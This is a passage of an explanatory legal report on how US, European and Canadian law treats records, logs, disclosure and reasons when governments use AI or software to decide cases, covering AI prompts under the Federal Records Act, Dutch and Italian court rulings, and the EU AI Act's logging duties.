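Under section 3101 of title 44 of the U.S. Code, every agency head must "make and preserve records containing adequate and proper documentation" of the agency's policies, decisions and procedures. Those records must also contain the information needed to protect the rights of "persons directly affected by the agency's activities", such as a woman whose disability payments stop. Because the duty covers making records as well as preserving them, an agency can breach it by letting a chatbot settle a case without recording anything.

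Section 3301, which appears in the National Archives' *Disposal of Records*, sets two conditions for information to count as a record. The agency must have made or received it in connection with public business. The agency must also have preserved it, or it must be "appropriate for preservation", as evidence of the agency's activities or for the value of its data.

The words "appropriate for preservation" stop an agency from escaping the Act by never filing anything. But the agency itself judges what it should file, under the regulations in eCFR's *Creation and Maintenance of Federal Records* (2009). Those regulations direct it to treat material as a record if it can't clearly tell whether it is one. The Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, can also decide for every agency whether something is a record.

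A different statute, the Presidential Records Act, covers the President's own records. It could matter for some of the prompts that HUD withheld from Democracy Forward, because HUD also claimed the presidential communications privilege. Harper suggests it probably did so because some prompts involved DOGE's main office, which considers itself covered by the Act.

### What the National Archives told agencies

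The main guidance on AI is the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a memorandum of 21 August 2026. It covers only records management. The National Archives wrote in its covering note that the guidance sets no policy on AI governance, privacy, security, ethical use or e-discovery (the handling of electronic evidence in lawsuits). An agency could therefore follow the memorandum and still breach its duties to a court.

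According to the memorandum, using an AI platform does not "in and of itself" create a federal record. The resulting material is more likely to be a record if officials relied on it to make a decision, used it in official business, circulated it or put it into an agency system. The agency's control over the material and any other legal or business need to keep it also matter.

In one example, an agency might require staff who use AI to search for documents requested under FOIA to save their prompts in each case file, because someone may later have to describe the search in a sworn declaration. The same reasoning supports saving a prompt that determines who gets a grant.

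The guidance requires much less for text that stays with the supplier. If a platform such as ChatGPT creates text and passively retains it, the National Archives thinks the agency has not necessarily "received" it. The agency receives the text when someone downloads it or otherwise captures it in an agency system and uses it officially. On this view, a chatbot's answer is rather like a web page that an official reads and closes. But the regulations define "received" more broadly, as accepting or collecting material in the course of official duties, however it arrives. An official who reads an answer on screen and acts on it has arguably accepted it.

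The argument about receipt doesn't apply to the prompt, because the official wrote it. Under the regulations, an agency "made" information if its staff created and recorded it in the course of their duties, by any method. An agency therefore made a prompt that its official typed into a supplier's website, wherever the supplier stores it. The remaining question is whether the prompt is appropriate for preservation.

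The memorandum lists prompts as likely records only if someone saved them in an agency system and either circulated them or used them for official purposes. Agencies don't have to treat saving as a strict condition, because the list gives only likely examples and the National Archives accepts elsewhere that material can be a record even if an agency's filing rules don't cover it. If saving were a strict condition, the duty to save a prompt would depend on whether someone had already saved it.

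### Applying the guidance to four cases

Suppose an official asks a model to mark 900 grant applications as eligible or ineligible, and her office refuses the ones marked ineligible. The prompt is very likely a record if she saved it on an agency system, because the office relied on it. If she left it in the chatbot's history, she could argue under the memorandum that it isn't a record. The better view is that it still belongs in the grant file, because it contains the rule the office applied and the regulations require agencies to document how they make and carry out decisions.

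An unused research query is usually not a record. In the National Archives' example, an employee exploring topics for a white paper asks an AI system a question, with its history switched on in case she wants to return to the answer. She then changes the paper's focus and never saves, shares or uses the material. Not treating the exchange as a record is sensible, although this seems to assume that the answer did not influence her change of focus. An official who drops an idea because of a chatbot's negative answer has relied on that answer, and perhaps nobody else knows.

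When a caseworker gives a supervisor an AI summary of a claim, the summary is probably a record. The regulations require agencies to keep drafts and rough notes that staff circulated for official purposes, if they contain unique information that helps explain a decision. A summary that the supervisor read in place of a 200-page file should qualify, because it may be the only document that shows what she knew about the claim.

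An audit trail, the memorandum's term for a log of a user's queries and results, is probably not a record if nobody opens it, even if the agency logs every employee and keeps the logs for months. It becomes a record if, for example, the security department copies it to investigate someone for misusing the system. Until then, the agency can delete it without the National Archives' approval. Someone challenging a refusal might later need the log to show that an official signed sixty refusals without opening them, but the agency may have already deleted it.

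### When may an agency destroy a record?

An agency may destroy a record only under a schedule, a list approved by the National Archives that states how long to keep each type of record. Under eCFR's *Federal Records; General* (2009), an agency must treat a record as permanent if no schedule covers it. The government-wide schedules don't yet cover data used to train AI, so an agency needs its own schedule before it can destroy any training data that counts as a record. The use of AI doesn't change how long an agency must keep most finished documents. For example, an agency keeps an email drafted by a model as long as it would keep any similar email.

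The shortest periods are in the National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023), which covers transitory and intermediary records. Agencies need transitory records only briefly, generally for less than 180 days, and can destroy them when they no longer need them for business or after a period fixed in advance. An intermediary record, such as a rough calculation, exists solely to create another record. An agency can destroy it once that other record exists or once the agency no longer needs it, whichever is later.

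The schedule excludes from both types any record that the agency needs for a legal or financial obligation, or to start, support or assess a decision, or to "provide evidence of decision-making".

The August memorandum describes transitory records as ones not needed for legal or financial obligations, but omits the exception's reference to decision-making. For intermediary records, it omits the whole exception and the requirement that the record exist solely to create another. It also allows destruction as soon as the next record exists. A records officer who read only the memorandum could delete the screening prompt once the office had its list of refused applicants. The schedule's wording should prevail because the memorandum only describes the schedule.

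Justin Fox's ChatGPT spreadsheet in the NEH case shows why those missing words could matter. The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023) lists a spreadsheet that staff have incorporated into a final document as an example of an intermediary record. Fox copied ChatGPT's answers into his combined list, so someone could have called the original sheet intermediary and deleted it, along with the prompt. But the same guidance excludes from this category early versions with comments or annotations that show decision-making and don't appear in the final record, and the prompt was that kind of information.

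Agencies can set stricter timetables. In August 2026 the Department of Energy replaced the flexible retention periods for electronic transitory and intermediary records with a fixed period of 180 days, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2026). Staff can no longer destroy these records as soon as they finish with them, or keep them longer than 180 days for business reasons.

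### A prompt destroyed before the lawsuit

People generally have six years to sue the federal government, although many statutes set their own deadlines, some as short as 60 days. For suits under the APA, the Supreme Court held in *Corner Post, Inc. v. Board of Governors* (2024) that the six years start when the plaintiff is injured. If an agency refuses someone's application, the injury normally occurs at the time of the refusal.

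The following example is invented, but it uses the Department of Energy's real 180-day period.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 January 2027 | An official uses a model to screen 900 grant applications and saves the prompt on a shared drive, labelled as transitory |
| 1 March 2027 | A small solar company receives a refusal that doesn't mention AI |
| 11 July 2027 | The prompt is 180 days old, and the department deletes it |
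| 3 April 2028 | The company learns from a news report that a model screened the applications |
| 5 June 2028 | The company sues under the APA |
| 1 March 2033 | The six-year limit expires |

The company sued more than four years before the deadline, but by then the prompt had been gone for almost eleven months. Under the Department of Transportation's seven-day deletion, an unfiled prompt would have been deleted on 19 January, before the company received its refusal.

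The prompt was never transitory under the schedule's exception, because it set the test that the company failed and so was evidence of decision-making. The official should have kept it for as long as the schedule for grant files required. The department could argue that it had no legal obligation to keep the prompt in July 2027, when nobody had threatened to sue, but the prompt would still be evidence of decision-making. The exception was a weak safeguard because the official labeled the prompt transitory herself, and no outsider had a reason to check the label before the deletion.

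A litigation hold would not have helped, because the company had no reason to ask about AI until April 2028. A hold is an instruction to stop deleting relevant material because a lawsuit has begun or someone reasonably expects one. Under eCFR's *Unlawful or Accidental Removal, Defacing, Alteration, or Destruction of Records* (2009), destroying a record that is subject to a hold or a FOIA request is unlawful, even if its normal retention period has ended. If the company had threatened to sue in May 2027, the department should have imposed a hold, and the prompt would have survived. A FOIA request for the prompt then would also have protected it.

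Another provision, section 3309, bars agencies from disposing of records about claims against the government until the claims are settled in what is now the Government Accountability Office. Its wording suggests that it covers disputes over money and accounts. Even if it also covered a suit like this one, the company had made no claim by July 2027.

A litigation hold can also protect material that isn't a federal record, because evidence rules depend on whether information is relevant to a dispute. Tsao (2026), in *a closer look the discoverability of artificial intelligence prompts*, warns that companies, which aren't subject to the Federal Records Act, may have to hand over their employees' prompts and outputs in litigation. An agency facing a lawsuit therefore can't safely delete an unread log just because the August memorandum treats it as a non-record. If it loses the log after it should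 have expected the suit, the court may impose sanctions.

The time limit creates a bigger problem for regulations. Corner Post, a shop that opened in 2018, joined a suit in 2021 against a 2011 rule on debit-card fees. Lower courts held that it was too late, but the Supreme Court held that the six-year limit could not start until the rule had injured the shop. If an agency uses AI to sort the comments on a rule it issues in 2027, a company that opens and is first injured by the rule in 2040 might be able to sue until 2046.

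Some late challenges would not depend on the AI material. The Congressional Research Service's *Corner Post and the Statute of Limitations for Administrative Procedure Act Claims* (2024) describes the case as a facial challenge, meaning an attack on the rule itself. The shop argued that the rule allowed higher fees than the statute permitted, which a court can judge largely by comparing the two texts. A company arguing in 2046 that the agency had overlooked important comments would need the 2027 digest much more.

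### Should agencies have to keep more?

The best argument for the National Archives' approach is the volume of prompts. More than 3.4 million people across government were using AI tools under discounted federal deals in May 2026, an official said in FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. If each sent ten prompts a working day, the government would produce about 8.5 billion a year. Storing them would be cheap, but staff would have to sort them, protect the personal information in them and search them to answer FOIA requests.

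Agencies are in the best position to know which exchanges with an AI system mattered. They have never had to keep every rough note, and they are legally required to manage records economically. They also don't always destroy records when they are allowed to. Nearly half of agencies reported finding records that answered a FOIA request even though the retention period had passed, according to OGIS (2025), the federal office that reviews compliance with FOIA.

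The volume of records justifies deleting millions of casual questions, but not a prompt that an office relied on to reject applicants. The prompts that affect the most people are also the easiest to save. Filing a hundred-word prompt that screens 900 applications takes an official only a minute.

The Department of the Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection* (2025) asks for more than the National Archives' memorandum, which came out a year later. ExecutiveGov reports that the Army document requires system owners to capture and manage the records their AI tools generate, and to ensure that all user interactions, including prompts, are properly identified. At least one very large organisation therefore thought the task reasonable, although this doesn't show that the Army has met these requirements.

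Critics worry that agencies will use gaps in the guidance to avoid scrutiny. *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (Ramzanali and Mullins, 2026) argues that agencies that fail to create records of their AI use effectively shield their decisions from oversight. The guidance's treatment of text held by suppliers makes this a real danger, because an official who copies nothing into an agency system has the best argument that she received nothing. The Archivist could close that gap by declaring that any prompt or output used to decide a person's case is a record, wherever the supplier stores it.

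Agencies would then need contracts that let them retrieve the text. The regulations already require agencies to secure government ownership and delivery of the necessary records when a contractor performs agency functions, though a supplier might deny that selling access to a chatbot is performing agency functions. In EPIC's *Generative AI could raise questions for federal records laws* (2024), the lawyer Enid Zhou questioned whether an agency responding to a FOIA request could search prompts stored by a company.

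Marcum (2026) objected on social media that the public seemed to have had no chance to comment on the memorandum. The Act requires public notice and a chance to comment before the Archivist approves an agency's proposal to dispose of its records. The memorandum can have a similar effect to such a proposal, although it isn't one, because agencies can delete material they classify as non-records without any schedule.

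Reporters in Washington state used requests under state law to obtain city officials' ChatGPT exchanges, according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026). They found that half of a letter the mayor of Bellingham wrote to seek money for a Native American tribe came word for word from the chatbot. The exchanges also led to allegations of bid-rigging. Colorado Springs refused to release its mayor's chatbot conversations, citing exemptions for deliberations and for work prepared for elected officials. As of September 2026, no court had published a decision on whether FOIA or a state public-records law covers such conversations.

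## What do European courts and laws require?

European law starts from the authority's duty to give its reasons to the person affected, whereas an American who wants to know how a model sorted her case depends largely on what the agency put in its record and what it chose to keep. Courts in several countries have extended the duty to give reasons to the data and assumptions inside government software. The EU's AI Act will add a duty to keep logs, but most of its rules for government decisions start in December 2027.

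### The duty to give reasons

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU legal acts to state the reasons they are based on. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions and gives people access to their own files. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, requires an institution to set out its reasoning clearly and unequivocally. Brandes notes that the Court treats inadequate reasons as a separate defect, whether or not the decision was lawful in substance.

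Article 41 binds only the EU's own bodies. National authorities make most decisions about Europeans' benefits, taxes and permits, and their duty to give reasons comes mainly from national statutes. Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands all have such a statute.

US agencies must also explain briefly why they refuse an application, so US and European law differ mainly in what happens once someone sues. The EU Court of Justice is about as strict on timing as the US Supreme Court was in *Chenery*, and an institution usually can't supply missing reasons during the lawsuit. National courts are often more forgiving. A German authority can add missing reasons while the case is in court. A French judge can uphold a decision on a new ground that the authority puts forward, if the other side has had a chance to answer it and the authority would have made the same decision on that ground. A German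 or French court may therefore accept an explanation that an American judge would reject as a post hoc rationalisation.

European courts are also freer than US courts to look beyond the authority's own file. In the Dutch nitrogen cases described next, the court asked an independent body of experts for a report, which a US court applying the record rule would seldom do. This makes gaps in the file easier to fill, although an expert can't examine a calculation that nobody saved.

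### The Dutch nitrogen software

Nitrogen from livestock damages protected natural areas in the Netherlands. From 2015 a national programme let authorities approve new sources of nitrogen near these areas, partly because they expected total pollution to fall. Software called AERIUS calculated how much nitrogen a farm would deposit and whether it needed a permit, and forecast the overall trend. An environmental group challenged permits for six farms in North Brabant.

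AERIUS was more open than most government software. It was available on a public website, with 190 factsheets about its methods and data. The Council of State (Raad van State), the highest general administrative court, still found that it could be a "black box" to the people affected. The court's *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), a 71-page judgment, includes a part on the programme's choices, data and assumptions.

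The court held that the responsible ministers had to publish all of these in good time, without waiting for a request, and in a form that outsiders could use. Publication had to let people have the material checked and dispute it with arguments, and let judges review decisions based on it. *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht* (Benhadi, 2019), an article on automated decisions in environmental law, lists ten of the gaps the court found. The published material left out how officials had estimated the share of farms that would close and how AERIUS allowed for animals being moved to farms near the Peel nature areas. It also lacked the calculations behind the threshold of 0.05 moles of nitrogen per hectare a year, below which projects needed no permit.

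An expert who read only the program's code might have missed all three gaps, because they concerned estimates and policy choices that people made before the program ran. Similarly, an AI system's code might not show why an agency chose a cut-off of 80 or told a model to treat doubtful cases as ineligible.

The court had already made similar demands in disputes about noise. In 2015 it reviewed plans to alter the southern ring road in Groningen. The minister admitted that the published noise study lacked the coordinates an expert would need to check or reproduce the results. She argued that attaching so much data was neither usual nor desirable, and that the objectors could have asked for it or made an appointment to see it. The court held that she should have attached the data without being asked. If there was too much to attach, she could put it online and say where. If that was impossible,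 the report had to list where people could inspect it. In 2016 the court rejected another noise study because the objector learned only at the hearing that she could request the data.

Input data alone may not explain a result. Benhadi describes a 2014 case in which someone entered a peak-noise correction that the rules did not allow. The program automatically ignored the entry, so the error did not affect the result. Anyone who read only the inputs would have thought the result was wrong.

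Benhadi reads these rulings as a general duty to disclose the inputs to automated decisions. The nitrogen judgment was narrower, since it imposed the duty on the ministers "in this case", but the next major ruling supports his reading.

### Automated property valuations

Dutch municipalities set a taxable value for every home, often using statistical models. According to *Van black box naar glass box* (2023), an Erasmus University thesis, these values are based on market data and the property's characteristics. In August 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court, which has the final say in tax cases, ruled on a taxpayer's complaint about access to the information behind such a valuation.

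The Court held that if a decision results wholly or partly from an automated process, and the person affected wants to check it, the authority must make the choices, data and assumptions behind it open to inspection and verification. Otherwise that person would be unable to see how the decision was made and would be at an unfair disadvantage in court. Because the duty covers partly automated decisions, an authority can't escape it by having an official approve an AI model's result.

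The two Dutch rulings differ on who has to act first. The ministers had to publish the nitrogen data without being asked, whereas the Supreme Court described a duty towards someone who wants to check a decision. Such a duty works for property tax, since every owner knows that the municipality estimated the value, but it works less well for a benefit claimant who doesn't know that a model scored her.

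An authority may also find that nobody can justify a number its software uses. In the Parket bij de Hoge Raad's *ECLI:NL:PHR:2023:1012* (2023), an advocate general, who advises the Supreme Court, discusses the black-box rulings in a dispute over the guides used to value certain buildings. The guides assume that a building keeps some residual value as it becomes technically outdated. The advocate general suggested investigating whether rules could derive that value verifiably from objective data and, if not, perhaps setting it at zero.

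An expert who enters the same coordinates into a noise model gets the same result each time, but a language model may produce different text from the same input. If a Dutch court applied these rulings to a refusal drafted by a language model, the authority could disclose the prompt, the model version and the documents the model received. The court would then have to decide whether a saved trace and repeated test runs made the decision verifiable, even if nobody could reproduce the exact text.

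### Italy's teacher assignments

Under a 2015 recruitment law, Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign newly hired teachers to posts across the country. Nobody could explain the results to teachers who complained that the algorithm had sent them to distant provinces and to types of school they had not chosen, while lower-ranked teachers got the posts they wanted.

In April 2019 the Italian Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, ruled for the teachers. It accepted that algorithms suited large, repetitive tasks with clear rules. But it treated the algorithm as an administrative act, so people had to be able to understand it and judges had to be able to review it. The authority had to disclose who made the algorithm, how they developed it, how it reached decisions, what priorities it applied and which data it used. The court found the procedure unlawful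 simply because nobody could understand how the algorithm had allocated the posts.

The Italian court went further than the US judge in the Houston teacher-scores case, who let a due-process claim proceed because the teachers could not verify their scores. The Italian court did not require the teachers in its case to prove that the algorithm had made a particular mistake. In December 2019 it also rejected the argument that suppliers' trade secrets justified withholding the information. It reasoned that a company that provides software for exercising public power accepts the transparency that this requires.

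The ministry could have met this standard by translating its program into ordinary rules, such as "fill each post with the highest-ranked teacher who asked for that province". No one can translate a language model into such rules. An authority using one might still comply if the model only applies written criteria and an official can check each result against them. It would struggle to comply if it used a model to choose the "most suitable" teacher without specifying the criteria.

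### France's limit on self-learning algorithms

France set a limit on such systems before one reached the courts. A 2018 data-protection law allowed authorities to make more individual decisions entirely by algorithm, and a group of senators asked the Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation, to strike down the provision.

In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that lets authorities make some decisions by algorithm alone, because the law contained safeguards. The authority must tell the person that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain the algorithm's main features. If it can't do so without revealing a protected secret, it can't rely on the algorithm alone. When someone appeals to the authority, an official must reconsider the case without relying only on the algorithm.

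The Council added that the authority must control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain in detail how the algorithm treated the person concerned. The authority therefore can't base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

Most language models don't revise themselves while people use them, because their developers release a fixed version and later replace it. But if a supplier replaces the version without telling the authority, the authority has not approved that change either. A French authority that let a rented model decide cases alone would therefore need a record of every version and of who approved it. The limit doesn't apply if an official makes the final decision, although the Council's test leaves room to argue about whether it applies when the official approves everything.

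French rules also specify what people can ask to know about a decision based on an algorithm, including one that an official made with its help:

- how, and how much, the algorithm contributed to the decision,
- which data it used and where they came from,
- the parameters, with their weights where relevant, as applied to the person's case, and
- the operations it carried out.

This list is one of the few in European law that resembles a specification for a decision log. It suits a formula much better than a language model, which has billions of parameters that mean nothing to a claimant.

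### Two rulings from the EU Court of Justice

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a Belgian human-rights group challenged Belgium's law implementing an EU directive on airline passenger data. Airlines send passengers' details to a national unit, whose software compares them with police databases and with criteria for identifying possible terrorists and serious criminals. The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly.

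Because the directive called for "pre-determined" criteria, the Court held that the units could not use self-learning systems that change the criteria or their weights without human intervention and review. It also worried that the opacity of such systems might make it impossible to find out why a program had flagged someone, which would deprive that person of an effective remedy in court. A person has to review every match individually. This review is needed because at least five out of six people the automated checks identified in 2018 and 2019 turned out to be wrong matches.

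The units must also document their processing so that others can check whether it was lawful. If the passenger goes to court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria and how the program applied them. The passenger must normally be able to examine them too, unless state security is at stake. The police don't have to reveal the criteria to every traveller in advance, because doing so might help people evade them.

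*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a private company. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. She asked the assessment company how it had reached its result, relying on Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. That article entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

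The Court held that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to give the disputed information to the court or the data-protection authority, which would weigh both sides' interests.

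Beaudouin and colleagues distinguish global explanations, which describe how a system works overall, from local explanations, which describe how it reached a single decision. The AERIUS judgment mostly required global explanations, while the Austrian customer was entitled to a local one. To tell her that a higher income would have changed her score, the company needs the data it used about her and a working copy of the model, so an authority that kept only the score couldn't give this kind of explanation.

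Article 15 also applies to most public authorities, although national laws can restrict it. The main limit of this particular right is that it covers only decisions made solely by automated means. In 2023 the Court held that producing a score can count as such a decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it. The rule would usually not cover a decision by a caseworker who reads an AI summary and then makes up her own mind.

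### Spain and Italy in 2025

A seven-year dispute over Spanish government software ended in September 2025. The software, BOSCO, checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a transparency organisation, argued that it was rejecting eligible people and asked for the source code in 2018. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and two lower courts upheld the refusal.

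Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to provide the code for BOSCO. It treated access to software that helps decide people's social rights as part of democratic oversight, and held that the government's objections did not outweigh that access. The ruling is useful for rule-based programs like BOSCO because a programmer can find a wrongly coded condition by reading the code. The code around a language model would reveal much less without the prompt, the model and test results.

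That same month Italy passed Law 132/2025, a general statute on AI. Article 14 allows public authorities to use AI only to support their decisions, and the official remains solely responsible. Authorities must also ensure that people can find out how the AI works and trace its use. This puts the courts' earlier principles into legislation and extends them to generative models. But the article does not specify which events authorities must log or how long they must keep the logs.

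### What the AI Act requires authorities to record

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the most detailed rules. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many systems used for public benefits, migration, policing, education and the courts (listed in Annex III), as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act calls the organisation that develops or supplies a system the provider, and the one that uses it the deployer. A welfare office that buys a scoring tool is a deployer.

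The European Commission's *Article 12*, the record-keeping rule, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor how the system operates. The listed purposes do not include helping someone challenge a decision. Article 12 specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The supplier of a benefits tool has much more freedom to decide what to log.

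Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to do the same. Both must keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Each is responsible only for logs under its control, so the welfare office may have no logs to keep if the supplier holds the only copy. Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists a decision about them.

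*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

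Article 86 fills a gap in the GDPR because it also covers decisions that are not solely automated. A caseworker who relies on a fraud score may have to explain its role even if she decided the case herself. But the practical effect may be limited, according to a piece published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society. The right covers only high-risk systems and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

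Some assistance tools may not be high-risk. Article 6 exempts certain systems that don't materially influence a decision, including those that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people. A supplier could describe a tool that summarises claim files as preparatory, but that is hard to defend if the official reads the summary instead of the file, because she can't consider anything the model leaves out.

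### What did the Digital Omnibus postpone?

These duties were due to apply in August 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26, but not Article 86, and did not change the wording of any of the four.

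| Duty | Start date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|
| Logging capability (Article 12) | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Keeping logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | The same two dates |
| Telling people that an Annex III system is used on them (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 |

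The delay does not apply to Article 86, because that article is in a different chapter of the Act. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, applies the Act generally from 2 August 2026 and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. The Austrian social ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual written before the Omnibus, gives the same date.

Claimants probably cannot use the right yet. It covers decisions based on "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", but the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes. A claimant could argue that Annex III already lists the systems, so a court can rely on the list alone. The authority's argument that the right is not yet usable seems stronger, because the list depends on Article 6, which also contains the exemptions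 and does not apply until December 2027.

The Act will generally not apply to high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules start unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Omnibus's introductory text says that if a supplier has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline, later units of the same type and model get the same grace period while the design stays unchanged. A welfare office could therefore buy an older model in 2029 and use it for months without having to meet the logging rules. The grace period covers "this Regulation" as a whole, so it may also delay the right to an explanation for those systems.

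The duty to give reasons, the GDPR and the national rulings already apply, so a Dutch authority can't refuse to disclose its assumptions on the grounds that Article 12 of the AI Act doesn't apply until 2027.

### Is six months long enough?

The AERIUS cases show how slowly a legal challenge can move. Their dates, taken mainly from the Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201600614/3/R2* (2019), give a sense of what six months of logs would have covered, though AERIUS may not count as AI under the Act.

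| Event | Date | Time since the permits |
|---|---|---|
| The province grants the permits | 14 December 2015 | |
| Six-month logs could be deleted | 14 June 2016 | 6 months |
| Hearings begin | 30 November 2016 | 11½ months |
| First judgment | 17 May 2017 | 17 months |
| EU Court of Justice answers the Dutch court's questions | 7 November 2018 | Almost 35 months |
| Final judgment | 29 May 2019 | 41½ months |

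An authority that deleted its logs at the first opportunity would have lost them five months before the first hearing. Another Dutch case, a challenge by campaigners to SyRI, took almost two years in a single court. SyRI combined government data to find people who might be committing welfare fraud. The District Court of The Hague's judgment, *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020), dates the campaigners' summons to 27 March 2018, and Meuwese's *Regulating algorithmic decision-making one case at the time* (2020) dates the ruling to 5 February 2020. The court held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life, partly because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough.

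Keeping logs for only six months is usually less of a problem than the comparison suggests, because Europeans have much less time to sue than Americans do. A person normally has six weeks to challenge a government decision in the Netherlands, one month in Germany and two months in France. The authority will therefore often learn of a dispute while it still has the logs. However, the AI Act doesn't expressly require it to stop deleting them at that point, whereas a litigation hold in the United States does.

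Six months is only the minimum for keeping logs. The Act requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for a tool that helps decide benefit claims, a period that ended while people could still appeal would hardly be appropriate. On that reading, the authority should keep the logs until the time for objecting has passed and any case has ended, though no court has yet confirmed this.

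The minimum retention period for logs is a bigger problem for someone who learns late that a model was used. Suppose an office in the Netherlands refuses a woman's benefit in January 2028 and she learns in September that a model scored her. She has missed the six-week deadline to challenge the refusal, though a court may excuse a delay that wasn't her fault. She can still ask for an explanation under Article 86, which sets no deadline for requests. But if the office deleted the logs in July, it may be able to tell her only that it used a scoring tool, not which facts raised her score. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from Europe's main consumer organisation, argues that Article 86 explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively, and the office's answer would not let her do that.

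Privacy law limits how much data authorities can keep for later review. In *Ligue des droits humains*, the EU Court of Justice ruled that governments could not store an air passenger's data for more than six months without objective evidence connecting the passenger to terrorism or serious crime. The log of a refused claim is easier to justify keeping, because the claimant may want to contest the decision. The GDPR lets her require an authority to keep data it no longer needs if she needs the data for a legal claim. But before the authority deletes the log, she has to know that a model was used, and the AI Act's duty to tell her won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

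## How do courts in Canada, Britain and Australia review AI-assisted decisions?

Canada, Britain and Australia share an English tradition of judicial review, but they give challengers different ways to find out how an official reached a decision. Canadian applicants get the official's reasons and a certified copy of the file. British applicants depend on the government's duty to be frank with the court, and Australian applicants can often demand a written statement of reasons. None of these is certain to reveal what software showed the official.

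### Canada: the reasons come first

Canadian courts follow the Supreme Court of Canada's 2019 *Vavilov* decision. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false Canadian names. The Registrar of Citizenship later cancelled his citizenship certificate under an exception for the children of foreign governments' representatives. Her decision letter was short, so the judges also read the junior analyst's report she had relied on. They found that she had not addressed strong arguments that the exception covered only people with diplomatic privileges, and Vavilov kept his citizenship.

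Under *Vavilov*, a judge usually asks whether a decision was reasonable, starting with the official's reasons. She reads them in light of the record, which includes the evidence, the person's arguments and any published policies that guided the official. If the reasons have a fundamental gap, she normally can't fill it with her own, and government lawyers can't fill it either. Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court remits case* describes *Bista*, a 2026 ruling in which the court would not let the lawyers replace a visa officer's reasons for refusing a student from Nepal.

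This approach resembles *Chenery*, but the judge's reading of the analyst's report shows how it could extend to AI. If an official signs a two-line refusal based on a model's summary, a Canadian court could treat the summary as part of the official's reasons, as long as someone kept it.

### What Chinook keeps and what it deletes

Most of the Canadian cases on software concern Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel that the immigration department developed in 2018. It takes details such as age and marital status from the department's permanent case system and arranges them in columns, so an officer doesn't have to open many screens. It also offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which the officer can adapt.

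Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) says that Chinook contains no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions. IRCC's *CIMM* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, reports that a sample study found efficiency gains of 18 to 30 per cent. It also says that Chinook stores no client data because the department did not want another database of personal information.

The evidence in a later case, the Federal Court's *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), shows what this means for a file.

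| Material | What it contains | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision notes | The officer's reasons | Kept in the permanent system |
| Application details | What the applicant submitted | Kept in the permanent system |
| Risk indicators | Warnings about patterns such as fraud | Noted in the permanent system, or "N/A" if there are none |
| Working notes | The officer's reminders to herself | Deleted daily |
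| Chinook spreadsheet | All of the above in one view | Deleted daily |

In a written question published on openparliament.ca, a politician asked why the department couldn't save details of decisions made with the tool. At a committee hearing, also published there, an MP asked whether the department kept officers' working notes. An official replied that officers record their determinations and decision notes in the permanent system.

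The department chose a student's case to seek a court's approval of the practice. Prehar's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools* reports that it filed an affidavit on whether the certified record was deficient without the spreadsheets. But in *Ocran v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2022), Justice Andrew Little of the Federal Court dismissed the student's challenge on other grounds, and the approval "never came", according to the law blog ABlawg (2022). The department noted that the two sides had not directly disputed whether the record was deficient.

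### Why attacks on the tool itself failed

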